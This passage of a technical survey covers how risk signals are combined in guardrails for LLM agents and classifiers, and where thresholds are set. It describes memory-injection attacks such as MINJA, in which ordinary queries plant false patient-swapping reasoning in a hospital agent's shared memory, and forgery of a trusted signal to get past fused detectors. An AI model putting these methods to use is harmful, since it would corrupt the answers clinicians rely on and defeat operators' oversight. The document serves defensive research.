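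A weighted average can dilute a strong warning from one signal. Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026) encountered this problem in an email filter, described in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*. Their average gave a weight of 0.35 to a message's links, 0.30 to its headers, 0.25 to its text and 0.10 to its attachments. If a message has no attachment, the remaining weights add up to 0.90. When its link scores 100 out of 100 for risk and its headers and text score 0, the average is 0.35 × 100 ÷ 0.90, or about 39. Noisy-OR gives 100 if the signals are treated as fully reliable.

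*SRD-GUARD* (2026) takes the unweighted mean of four LLMs' risk scores, each from 0 to 10, so that any one model's errors have less influence. If three models give 1 and the fourth gives 9, the mean is 3. This helps if the fourth model is wrong, but does harm if only that model noticed an attack.

Noisy-OR has the opposite weakness, because one badly chosen signal can raise the risk scores of many harmless items. Ismail and colleagues first used a "content risk" signal that measured how unlike legitimate mail a text was. Ordinary advertising spam scored high on it, and the filter labelled 58% of spam as phishing. When they replaced this signal with the estimated probability of phishing, the filter mislabelled only 0.4% of spam and still caught 88.1% of phishing, down from 89.8%. The tests used 10,677 emails, static attacks and simple stand-ins for the link and header checks, so the difference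 between the two versions is more informative than the exact rates.

Many weak warnings can also add up under noisy-OR. Ten signals that each carry a risk of 0.1 give a combined risk of 0.65. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, limits this in a system that looks for intruders on a company network. Each warning updates the running risk by

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w), where w = s ÷ (1 + f/10).

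Here, s is the warning's score and f is the number of times a day that its rule fires. A score of 0.9 counts as 0.45 if the rule fires ten times a day and 0.09 if it fires ninety times. When the combined risk reaches 0.7, the system raises an alert only if two signals support it or one has a weight of at least 0.5. In simulations of a large company's network, Canale's fusion methods found 11 to 19 percentage points more attacks than conventional rules tuned to the same network, when each was allowed ten false alarms a day. The simulated logs were unusually complete, which favours any method that combines them.

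A majority vote rejects fewer items than a veto. In the earlier example of three independent checks, replacing the veto with a majority vote raises the miss rate from 0.8% to 10.4% but cuts the false rejection rate from 8.7% to about 0.3%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a guarantee for votes among an odd number of models. If more than half of them give the same correct answer for every permitted variation of an input, the vote is correct for all those variations. The guarantee does not help when one specialised check is right and the others detect no problem, as with item A.

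### The likelihood-ratio rule

Probability theory supplies a fusion rule of its own, provided the developer knows how often each result occurs among attacks and among legitimate items. It works with odds, so one attack for every 1,000 legitimate items is odds of 1 to 1,000. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of attack after the checks = prior odds × (probability of these results for an attack ÷ probability of these results for a legitimate item).

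The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If a guard model flags 40% of attacks and 4% of legitimate items, a flag has a ratio of 10. A pattern rule that matches 60% of attacks and 15% of legitimate items has a ratio of 4.

If the two checks are independent among attacks and among legitimate items, both flag 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% of attacks and 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.6% of legitimate items. The combined ratio is 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40, the product of the checks' separate ratios, 10 and 4. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the new odds are 40 to 1,000, so the chance that an item flagged by both checks is an attack is 40 ÷ 1,040, or about 4%.

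Now suppose the guard model has learned to react to the same phrases as the pattern rule, and everything it flags also matches the rule. Then 40% of attacks and 4% of legitimate items trigger both checks. The combined ratio is only 10, and the chance of attack is about 1%. Once the guard model has flagged an item, the rule match adds no information. Multiplying by 4 anyway counts the same evidence twice and makes the estimate about four times too high.

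The error grows quickly with more checks. Four copies of a check with a ratio of 10 would give a combined ratio of 10,000 and an apparent 91% chance of attack, when the right answer is still 1%. Such overlap is plausible in practice. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines defences in which several checks read the internals or outputs of the same model.

Developers can weaken each piece of evidence to allow for overlap. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) studies this in court cases, which typically have 20 to 25 paragraphs of partly repetitive facts. One of its methods scales the evidence by 1 ÷ √K for K paragraphs. If a developer applied that factor as an exponent to each of the four copied ratios, the product would be 100 instead of 10,000, which is still ten times too high. A fixed discount can't be right for both independent evidence and exact copies.

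A developer can account for an item's provenance in the prior odds. Suppose one in 1,000 items overall is an attack, but one in 100 emails from strangers is. For a stranger's email, the developer can start from odds of about 1 to 100, and the two independent signals above then put the chance of attack at about 29% instead of 4%.

### Learning the weights from examples

Logistic regression is closely related to the likelihood-ratio rule. Taking logarithms turns the rule's product of ratios into a sum, and the z in the logistic formula is the logarithm of the odds of attack. Unlike that rule, logistic regression fits all the weights together. If two checks usually respond to the same items, each can receive a smaller weight than it would alone, which reduces double counting.

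The constant b in the formula includes the prior odds of an attack, which come from the training data. Suppose half of the training examples were attacks and the model gives a new item a risk of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only about one item in 1,000 is an attack in real use, the correct odds are about 9 to 1,000, a risk of about 0.009. The developer can correct the score by changing b if they know the share of attacks in real use.

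Saka measured how a wrong prior affects calibration. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each scored 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Half of the cases had ended in a finding of a violation, but the fusion methods assumed the training data's rate of 89.8%. Calibration error, the typical gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency, rose from 0.16 to 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.21 to 0.46 for GPT-5.5. A plain average of the same paragraph scores gave errors of 0.16 and 0.13, respectively. The fusion methods also ranked the cases no better than the models' own overall judgements did.

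Fitted weights can also depend too much on the attacks in the training data. Ismail and colleagues tried a learned combiner made of many small decision trees. With 1% of harmless mail blocked, it caught 99% of phishing, compared with 63% for the weighted average. But its advantage collapsed when they left whole families of attacks out of the training data, because it had memorised the families it had seen. So they kept calibrated noisy-OR.

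Le and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency learned the weights of a simpler rule, the weighted sum. They tried many combinations of weights and thresholds and chose those with the best F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms. Each judge could give only six possible scores, so many sets of weights led to identical decisions and a coarse search was enough. Their data included 770 legitimate prompts from public-service chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o had refined automatically against those chatbots. Some pairs of judges did slightly better than one judge, but adding more models often made the results worse.

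Carefully tuning the weights may gain little, even when a combination works well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, found that equal weights were nearly optimal for its best pair of classifiers. But guessing the weights can work badly. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) scored whole conversations using hand-set weights, and the score did only a little better than chance.

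### How published systems chose their weights

Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues (2025), in *Sentra-Guard*, describe a prompt filter with a three-part weighted sum. The system translates each prompt into English and then computes three risks. A trained classifier estimates the probability of harm, a search tool measures the prompt's similarity to known attacks, and a general language model judges whether "harmful" or "safe" describes it better. The combined risk is

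S = w₁ × classifier + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × general model.

The filter blocks a prompt if S reaches a threshold. If S falls just short, or the three parts disagree, a person decides. Reviewing disagreements partly makes up for the weakness of averaging, since item A, with three high signals and one very low one, would go to a reviewer despite its passing score. In the published algorithm, however, the person sees only prompts below the threshold, so review can catch an attack that the score missed but can't unblock a legitimate prompt.

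When the reviewer confirms an attack, the system adds it to the collection of known attacks. This takes less than two minutes, compared with two to four hours to retrain the classifier. The next similar prompt gets a higher similarity score without any change to the weights.

Hasan and colleagues don't give the values of the three weights, and they tuned the threshold on their own main dataset. They report that the filter missed one of 24,145 static attacks, a prompt with look-alike characters from another alphabet, and wrongly flagged seven harmless prompts. These results deserve caution because the test set was supposed to be 15% of HarmBench-28K, which is only 4,200 prompts, far fewer than 24,145. They also describe a second collection as reserved for testing in one passage and as part of the classifier's training data in another. The main comparison lists the general model alone, at 89%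 accuracy, but not the trained classifier alone, so it is unclear how much the fusion contributed.

TrustBench, a system that Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026) present in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, scores an action after an agent proposes it and before it runs:

T = 0.3 × calibrated confidence + 0.7 × runtime checks.

The first part starts with the agent's stated confidence. Sharma and colleagues had an LLM judge rate earlier answers, then used isotonic regression to map stated confidence to the quality achieved, separately for each agent and field of work. The runtime checks include whether a cited source exists and whether financial data is out of date. Depending on the score, the system allows the action, gives a warning or blocks it.

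Sharma and colleagues say they chose the weights of 0.3 for confidence and 0.7 for the runtime checks "empirically", because the checks were more reliable, but they don't report results for other weights. In tests on medical, financial and general questions with small open models such as Llama 3 8B, confidence alone reduced harmful actions only slightly, while the full system cut them to between 10% and 13% of their original number. They didn't test the runtime checks alone, so we can't tell from these results whether including confidence helps. Using checks designed for one field in another increased harm by 25% to 35%. The tests covered only agents' own mistakes, not attacks, and an injection that made an agent sound more confident could presumably raise the confidence part of the score.

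AgentAudit rates whole agents rather than single items. It uses a more elaborate weighted sum, with a safeguard against averaging. Nag and colleagues give weights of 0.15 each to preserving the user's instruction and to correct tool results. Planning, tool selection, tool use and alignment get 0.10 each. Memory, faithfulness to tool results and security get 0.08 each, and consistent execution gets 0.06. They ranked these by how much a failure at one stage harms the later ones, and they note that they have not yet calibrated the weights on data.

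With these weights alone, an agent with a security grade of 0 and perfect grades elsewhere would score 92 out of 100. The cap lowers that to 30. GPT-5 received 30 on two of the nine tasks, an email containing an injection and an attempt to make the model ignore its safety rules. The cap also makes the total jump when the security grade reaches 30. If every other grade is 100, a security grade of 29.9 gives a total of 30, while a grade of 30 gives 94.4. A moderation layer could score single items the same way, averaging most signals but capping the total whenever a critical check fails.

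Habler and colleagues set their scanner's default weights by hand, at 1.0 for the retrieval-rate signal and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the rest. They tested combinations of signals on a collection of about 5,000 items with ten planted hubs, which were static and not designed to evade the scanner. The retrieval-rate signal alone ranked eight of the hubs among the ten most suspicious items. Adding the signal for spread across topics raised that to ten, and using all the signals lowered it to nine. One hub is too small a difference to prove much, but the result gives no reason to assume that each extra signal improves the score.

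### What happens when an attacker forges one signal

Biometrics researchers studied forged signals long before LLM agents existed. A multimodal biometric system identifies people by two or more traits, such as face and fingerprint, and combines the match scores. In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) argued that an impostor may need to forge only some of the traits, and that more traits give an intruder more points to attack. Many people had assumed that an impostor would have to forge every trait.

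In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) tested the assumption with scores from 517 people. Their system multiplied the likelihood ratios for face and fingerprint, treating the two as independent. They set the threshold to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. Then they simulated perfect forgeries by replacing an impostor's score for one trait with the genuine user's and leaving the other unchanged.

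| Trait the impostor forged | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| Face | 10% |
| Fingerprint | About 70% |

The likelihood-ratio rule gives the most influence to evidence that best separated genuine users from impostors in ordinary data. Suppose a fingerprint match is 10,000 times as likely from the genuine user as from an ordinary impostor, and a poor face match is 20 times as likely from an impostor. The combined evidence still favours the genuine user by 10,000 ÷ 20, or 500 to 1. This is correct if nobody forges fingerprints, but an attacker gains the most by forging the signal that looked most reliable in testing.

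Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues pointed out that perfect forgeries are a worst case and proposed tests with less exact copies. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) compared sum, product and Bayesian rules over a range of forgery quality. The fused systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single ones. These results still support combining signals, but an attacker may not have to defeat all of them.

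A possible remedy is to include forgery in the fusion rule. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* proposed two rules that consider how secure each trait is, as well as how well it matches. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) describes rules that change the impostor side of the likelihood ratio. For a single trait with perfect forgeries, the change amounts to

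probability of a score from an impostor = q × its probability from the genuine user + (1 − q) × its probability from an ordinary impostor,

where q is the share of impostors who forge the trait. The likelihood ratio in favour of the genuine user can then never exceed 1 ÷ q. If 1% of impostors forge fingerprints, the ratio of 10,000 falls to about 99, and the evidence after the poor face match is only 5 to 1.

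The same formula applies to a moderation layer, with legitimate items in place of genuine users and attacks in place of impostors. Like Singh's provenance cap, it limits how much trust an item can gain from a signal that attackers can forge. Estimating q is difficult because it changes as attackers learn about the defence. If every attacker rewrites the text until the classifier scores it like ordinary legitimate text, q is 1, and a good score from that classifier is no evidence that an item is safe.

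## What happened when a trust score guarded an agent's memory?

In January 2026, Sunil and colleagues tested a composite trust score as a guard on an agent's long-term memory, using two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the guard rejected every candidate memory, including legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave 54 poisoned records a perfect score of 1.0 and admitted them all.

### An attack that uses ordinary questions

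The agent answers hospital staff's questions about patients, such as how long someone's last stay in intensive care was. It writes code to search the records database, then saves the question and the code in its memory. When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar saved questions and their code to use as worked examples. All staff share one memory, so a doctor benefits from questions that a nurse asked earlier, but anyone who can ask a question can also influence the answers that colleagues get.

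*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the attack, called MINJA, short for "memory injection attack". It is designed for an attacker who has an ordinary account and no direct access to the memory. The attacker asks about one patient and adds a false claim that leads the agent to look up another. The agent saves its mistaken reasoning, and over several questions the attacker phases the claim out of the questions until the saved records resemble ordinary ones. When a clinician later asks about the first patient, the agent may retrieve these records, copy the mistake and return the second patient's data, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

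Dong and colleagues ran static attacks on agents built with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions got malicious reasoning into memory, and the attack then succeeded on 76.8% of later questions about the target. Success varied widely by task, with 57% for swapping patients in one hospital dataset (MIMIC-III) and 90% for swapping drugs in another (eICU). Giving each user a separate memory would block the simplest form of the attack, but staff would lose the benefit of shared memory, and an attacker could still take over someone's account.

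### Correct memories weaken the attack

Sunil and colleagues first attacked the agent without a defence. They used one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the false claim. In some tests the memory began empty, and in others it held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
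|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | About 6% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The agent measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Correct records that named only the targeted patient were closer to the clinician's question than poisoned ones, which contained extra text, so the correct records took most of the three places in the prompt. Increasing the number of attack questions from two to four made little difference.

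When the agent retrieved more records, they included the poisoned ones again. The memory held ten records, six correct and four poisoned, so an agent that retrieves ten would read all of them. This fits a broader finding in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital, where the agent's memory would hold far more correct records. Dong and colleagues' results support this only in part. When they increased the number of legitimate questions from 25 to 100, attack success on MIMIC-III fell from 69% to 31%. On eICU it fell only from 96% to 89%, and for a shopping agent it stayed at about 97% or above. The hospital result also depends on having correct records about the targeted patient. Sunil and colleagues didn't test a memory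 with records only about other people, as the agent would have for a newly admitted patient.

### How the defence scores a memory

The defence has two layers. The first is the input and output gate described earlier, which skips suspicious questions and subtracts a fixed penalty for each check that the agent's code or answer fails. The second layer, which Sunil and colleagues call memory sanitisation, works in four steps:

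1. It takes a starting score from the gate's model, which judges whether the code is safe, whether it is relevant to the question and whether the answer matches the known correct one.
2. It adjusts the score after checking the answer against the dataset again and searching for dangerous code and for phrases that redirect one patient to another. It can also rerun the code in a sandbox.
3. It stores the record only if the score is high enough and no critical check has failed, which adds a partial veto to the score.
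4. When the agent later retrieves memories, the layer lowers each record's trust according to its age and drops those below a threshold. It also blocks known poisoning phrases, then ranks what is left by similarity and trust together.

The paper doesn't give the size of the penalties, the threshold for storing a record or the rate at which trust decays, so readers can't recompute the scores.

The test is easier than real use because the researchers could compare the agent's answer with the dataset's correct label. A hospital that already had the correct answer would have no reason to ask the agent, so a deployed version would have to rely more on the model's judgement and on pattern checks.

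### The two runs

The attack set had 101 questions, each hiding a false redirect between patients in a plausible clinical request. The attacks were static, and in each run the same model served as both agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate memories | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Mean score of rejected memories | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Highest score of a rejected memory | 0.40 | 0.40 |
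| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Scores of stored memories | None stored | All 1.0 |
| Stored memories that were poisoned | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the evaluation matched only two of the 101 attack questions to a decision by the memory layer, and both were rejections. Sunil and colleagues report this as a blocking rate of 2% and a leakage rate of 0%. They suggest that the gate stopped many of the other 99 questions earlier but don't say how many, so neither figure describes the whole defence, and a miss rate can't be calculated from this run.

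The evaluation didn't count the other 21 rejected memories as attacks, and Sunil and colleagues conclude that the layer also rejected legitimate records. Storing nothing keeps out poisoned records, as switching off the memory would, but it also keeps out the correct records that had cut attack success from 62% to about 6%. If a poisoned record did get through later, there would be no correct records to compete with it.

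With Gemini 2.0 Flash, about two-thirds of the stored memories (54 of 82) were poisoned, and the other 28 were legitimate. The paper doesn't say how many of the 69 rejected memories were attacks, so we can only calculate a range for the error rates. If all 69 were attacks, the memory layer missed 44% of the attacks that reached it (54 of 123) and rejected nothing legitimate. If all 69 were legitimate, the memory layer missed every attack and rejected 71% of the legitimate records (69 of 97).

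The 54 poisoned memories and the 28 legitimate ones all had the same trust score, so no threshold could have separated them in this run. Any threshold between 0.40 and 1.0 would have led to the same decisions.

For the same reason, filtering at retrieval couldn't help. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.5, the trust filter kept all 82 memories. Ranking by trust wouldn't help either, because every score was tied, so only similarity to the question would decide the order. MINJA's records are designed to look like ordinary questions so that their similarity is high.

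Sunil and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to the model's overconfidence, and describe the defence as a "confidence filter" rather than a "security filter". The attack questions included plausible reasons for the redirect, and the guard accepted them, much as confident wording had led to high reliability scores in Singh's tests.

The paper doesn't explain how the attacker's questions got past the input gate. It identifies the 54 poisoned memories by instructions that follow a certain keyword, and that keyword is on the gate's list of suspicious phrases. The paper also doesn't explain how poisoned records passed a check against known answers. The agent may sometimes have answered the attacker's question correctly, so that the saved record paired a right answer with a harmful instruction.

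We also can't tell from this comparison whether Gemini 2.0 Flash was the weaker guard or whether, as the agent, it produced records that were harder to judge. Running each model as the guard for the other would have separated these effects. A change of model distorted a result in an earlier version of *The Price of Safety*, which attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to a memory filter. Of that loss, 2.9 points came from running the filtered and unfiltered agents on different models.

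### Testing the layers separately

Sunil and colleagues describe plans to test the input gate alone, the output gate alone, several thresholds, and the system with and without the sandbox, but they report no results from these tests. They report which memories the defended agent stored, but not how often attacks against it succeeded.

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing figures. It tested the two layers separately with ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 1,227 static attacks. Some attacks put the harm in a single record, some spread it over several records that each looked harmless, and some stayed dormant until a particular task came up. For example, a dormant instruction might apply only to month-end reports. The table gives the average attack success rate.

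| Defence | All attacks | Single record | Spread over records | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Input and output moderation | 31% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27% | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| LLM judge before storage | 18% | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Consistency check before storage | 20% | 5% | 23% | 28% |

Each layer roughly halved attack success, and accuracy on clean tasks stayed at about 93%, compared with 94% without a defence. The total rejection in the GPT-4o-mini run was therefore not inevitable with this design. But an LLM judge did better overall than either layer, so the more elaborate scoring had no clear advantage. These attacks also differed from MINJA, and an average over ten models can hide differences like the one between the two original runs.

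Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen MINJA's attack questions. When told specifically to look for swapped patient data, it caught 131 of 135 attacks on MIMIC-III but none on the shopping agent. When told to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of 135 attacks on the shopping agent and 123 of 135 on MIMIC-III, where it also flagged 34 of 50 legitimate questions.

*MEMSAD* (2026) describes a composite defence that uses a veto in place of an earlier weighted sum. The defence detected every MINJA record in the paper's test, with a false rejection rate of at most 4%. An anomaly detector made all of these detections. Another check looked for a hidden watermark in the text, but it didn't help because the agent itself had saved the poisoned records through the normal route.

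Sunil and colleagues used attack workloads in their runs, so their results show little about how the defense affects ordinary users. *The Price of Safety* measured that effect with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as both agent and guard, on conversations that contained no attacks. A check before storage blocked 0.4% of messages. A filter at retrieval dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, but this affected 14.9% of questions because each question drew on ten memories. A reviewer who didn't know which condition the memories came from found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled drops.

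The retrieval filter had less information than the check before storage because it evaluated a short extracted memory without the message that the memory came from. It also evaluated the same memory again every time the agent retrieved it. The study still found no measurable loss of accuracy, but with only 255 questions it could have missed a loss of a few points.

### Why lowering trust with age is a weak defence

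Trust decay lowers a memory's score as it ages, on the theory that older information is more likely to be outdated or corrupted. Sunil and colleagues expected it to make the agent "self-healing", with poisoned records gradually losing their influence. Neither run tested this, because the first stored nothing that could age and the results of the second include no test over time.

A common form of decay, used here only as an illustration, is

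effective trust = starting trust × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life).

With a half-life of 30 days and a threshold of 0.5, a record that starts with a score of 1.0 stays usable for 30 days, and one that starts at 0.6 lasts about eight. The formula uses only a record's score and age, so a true record expires as quickly as a false one with the same score. In the Gemini run, poisoned and legitimate records of the same age would have expired together.

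Decay can help the attacker. Under this formula, a poisoned record stored today with a score of 1.0 outranks an equally relevant correct record from last week, whose trust has fallen to 0.85. Dong and colleagues note that a MINJA attacker can act at any time, including just before the victim asks a question. Decay also gradually removes the older correct records that made the attack fail in the undefended tests.

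Age alone doesn't make a poisoned memory harmless either. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) planted false memories by altering images that users shared with assistants running on GPT-4o-mini. They then asked about the false memory immediately, after three more exchanges or after six. The attack succeeded 45%, 55% and 50% of the time in one memory system, and 65%, 45% and 75% of the time in another. The test was small and short, and neither system deliberately lowered trust with age, but the results give no sign that new conversation displaces a false memory.

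Singh's system uses an alternative to treating old memories as suspect. A belief that nobody has confirmed for a long time drifts towards an even split between the possible values, so the agent becomes unsure of the old fact instead of discarding it. Singh notes that the tests never triggered this mechanism.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) lowers trust in response to bad behaviour. It scores each agent that writes to the memory as *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), where *a* grows with evidence of good behaviour and *b* with evidence of bad behaviour. A new agent has *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, so its trust score starts at 0.67. In one simulation, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content. Its trust score fell from 0.90 to 0.25.

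In the hospital, this would mean scoring each member of staff, because attackers and clinicians use the same channel and labelling the channel can't tell them apart. The score would fall only after the system had recognised some bad records, and by then others might already be in memory.

### Checking claims against a trusted database

Sunil and colleagues propose separating trust from safety by checking a claim's effect against a database that the agent can't change. If a question contains the claim that one patient's data now belongs to another, the system would check the database before storing the record. This would provide the outside information that Karunanidhi argued a text filter lacks.

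The proposal suits the patient-swapping attack well because a hospital already keeps an authoritative list of patients, and a lookup gives a definite answer that persuasive wording can't change. The check could also run when the agent uses a memory. If a doctor asks about one patient and the agent's code searches for another, ordinary software can compare the two identifiers and stop the search unless the hospital's list links them. This would work even if the poisoned record were already in memory with a perfect trust score.

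The lookup still depends on recognising that a text contains a claim to check. If an LLM does this, an attacker can try to word the claim so that the model misses it. Comparing identifiers in the finished code avoids much of this problem, but it works only for harms that produce a mismatch. The database also has to stay up to date. Hospitals sometimes merge duplicate patient records, and an unchangeable database would cause the agent to reject every genuine merge.

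Many memories, such as a doctor's preferred report layout, can't be checked against any database. A dormant instruction to copy someone in on future reports isn't a factual claim, so the system would have to check whether the user had authorised it. An attack spread over several records may consist entirely of true statements.

The tested defense most similar to the proposal is Gao and colleagues' consistency check, which examines each record before storage but doesn't look it up in a trusted database. It cut the success rate of single-record attacks from 45% to 5%, but attacks spread over several records still succeeded 23% of the time, and dormant attacks 28%.

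## Where should the threshold be set?

A threshold turns a trust score into a decision to allow or block, and setting it to miss fewer attacks means rejecting more harmless content. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) measured this tradeoff for several detectors in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*. One was DeBERTa, a small language model that they trained to tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. On static harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions, it missed 66% of the attacks at a false rejection rate of 1%, 48% at 5% and 41% at 10%. Raising the false rejection rate from 1% to 5% cut the miss rate by 18 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 10% cut it by only 7 more.

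These figures don't tell a developer which point to choose. That depends on what each error costs.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs

Let p be the probability that an item is an attack, c_miss the cost of letting an attack through and c_reject the cost of blocking a legitimate item. Passing the item costs p × c_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c_reject. Blocking is cheaper when

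p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_reject,

which rearranges to

p > c_reject ÷ (c_reject + c_miss).

Suppose the shop loses $2 of an employee's time when the layer blocks a genuine email, and $200 when an attack gets through. The layer should then block any email with a risk above 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%, which means a trust score below 0.99. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold would be 50%. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so a developer doesn't need exact amounts.

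The rule needs a calibrated risk score with fine enough steps. Le and colleagues' judges used only six evenly spaced scores, so a threshold of 0.01 would have had the same effect as one of 0.19. If the score can't be calibrated, the developer can try many thresholds on labelled examples, adjust the results for how common attacks are in real use, and keep the threshold with the lowest total cost.

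### Keeping the costs out of the judge's prompt

One option is to tell an LLM judge how harmful each type of error would be and let it decide. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on code review, where the judge estimates the probability that a code change (a "patch") will fail its tests. The study used 360 programming issues, each with one patch that had passed and one that had failed.

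The cost of an error shouldn't affect a model's estimate of the probability that a patch is faulty. But when Kudum and colleagues changed the prompt from equal costs to a tenfold penalty for accepting a bad patch, the models' stated probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Part of this was ordinary variation between runs, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all of it may have been. Mistral-medium-3.5 often gave the threshold printed in its prompt as its probability.

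The table gives the average penalty per issue on the 400 patches in the final test, with a penalty of 10 for a bad acceptance and 1 for a bad rejection. Rejecting every patch would give an average penalty of 1.

| Reviewer | Reviewer told the high cost and left to decide | Equal-cost prompt, high-cost threshold applied in code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
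| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 (in Codex) | 3.74 | 1.08 |

This is a good reason to ask the judge only for a risk estimate and to keep the threshold in ordinary code. Even then, none of the reviewers beat rejecting everything at this cost ratio. When each reviewer's score was combined with a second model's and calibrated, 58% to 68% of patches were accepted at equal costs and none at ten to one. Half of the patches in the test were bad, and the scores were too weak to bring any patch's estimated risk below 9.1%. A guard that rejects everything, like the GPT-4o-mini memory guard, may therefore need better signals before a different threshold can help.

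### When attacks are rare

Real traffic contains far fewer attacks than most test sets, so the false rejection rate matters much more. If a million items include 100 attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks stops 95 of them, while each percentage point of false rejection blocks about 10,000 legitimate items.

| False rejection rate | Attacks blocked | Legitimate items blocked | Share of blocked items that are attacks |
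|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

At a false rejection rate of 1%, a person reviewing every blocked item would see about 105 legitimate items for each attack. Even at 0.05%, five out of six blocked items would be legitimate.

The second row optimistically assumes that detection stays at 95%. With the same detector, loosening the threshold enough to cut false rejections to 0.05% would also miss more attacks. If the detector caught only 60 attacks at that setting, returning to the stricter threshold would stop 35 more attacks and block about 9,500 more legitimate items, or roughly 271 for each extra attack stopped. That would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did more harm than 271 false rejections. A developer can apply the cost rule this way using only the counts at two thresholds.

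Low false rejection rates are also hard to verify. Even with no false rejections, a test would need about 6,000 legitimate items to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.05%. Biswas's 399 legitimate prompts could support a claim that the rate is below 1%, but they are too few to show that it is below 0.05%.

### Small error rates over long tasks

An agent may take dozens of actions in one task, and a false block on any of them can interrupt the task. If the layer wrongly blocks each legitimate action with probability f, independently, the chance of at least one false block in n legitimate actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 1%, 39% of tasks with 50 legitimate actions would have at least one false block.

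| False rejection rate per action | 10 actions | 50 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |

The layer would need a false-block rate of about 0.1% per action to limit false blocks to 5% of 50-action tasks. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a task full of administrative commands will trigger the same rule repeatedly. Fewer tasks would then be affected than the table shows, but each would have several false blocks.

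The harm from a false block, c_reject, depends on what happens next. If the agent stops, a false block wastes the whole task. If the agent gets an explanation and can try another way, c_reject is much smaller, and the developer can set a stricter threshold.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Most published comparisons rank detectors by a measure that gives false rejections no special weight. Akinrele and Gowda compared detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts, and then compared them at a fixed false rejection rate. They trained each detector three times on about 700 prompts and tested it on material from other sources. All the attacks were static.

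| Test material | Best detector by macro-F1, and attacks it caught at 1% false rejections | Best detector at 1% false rejections, and attacks it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 34% | RoBERTa with structural rules, 46% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with attack-like words | Word frequencies, 23% | DeBERTa, 35% |
| A general injection benchmark | Sentence meanings with structural rules, 6% | RoBERTa with structural rules, 12% |

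RoBERTa is another small language model, and the structural rules check for things like attempts to replace earlier instructions. Fixing the false rejection rate at 1% changed which detector performed best in all three tests. The second result is the least certain, because DeBERTa's detection rate varied widely between the three training runs. Akinrele and Gowda also read the 1% figures off the test results. A deployed layer has to set its threshold beforehand, so its false rejection rate could be higher or lower than 1%.

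They also tested ProtectAI-v2, the classifier from Biswas's experiments. At a 1% false rejection rate, it caught none of the injections in the second test but beat the other detectors in the third, so a developer would have drawn opposite conclusions about it from the two tests.

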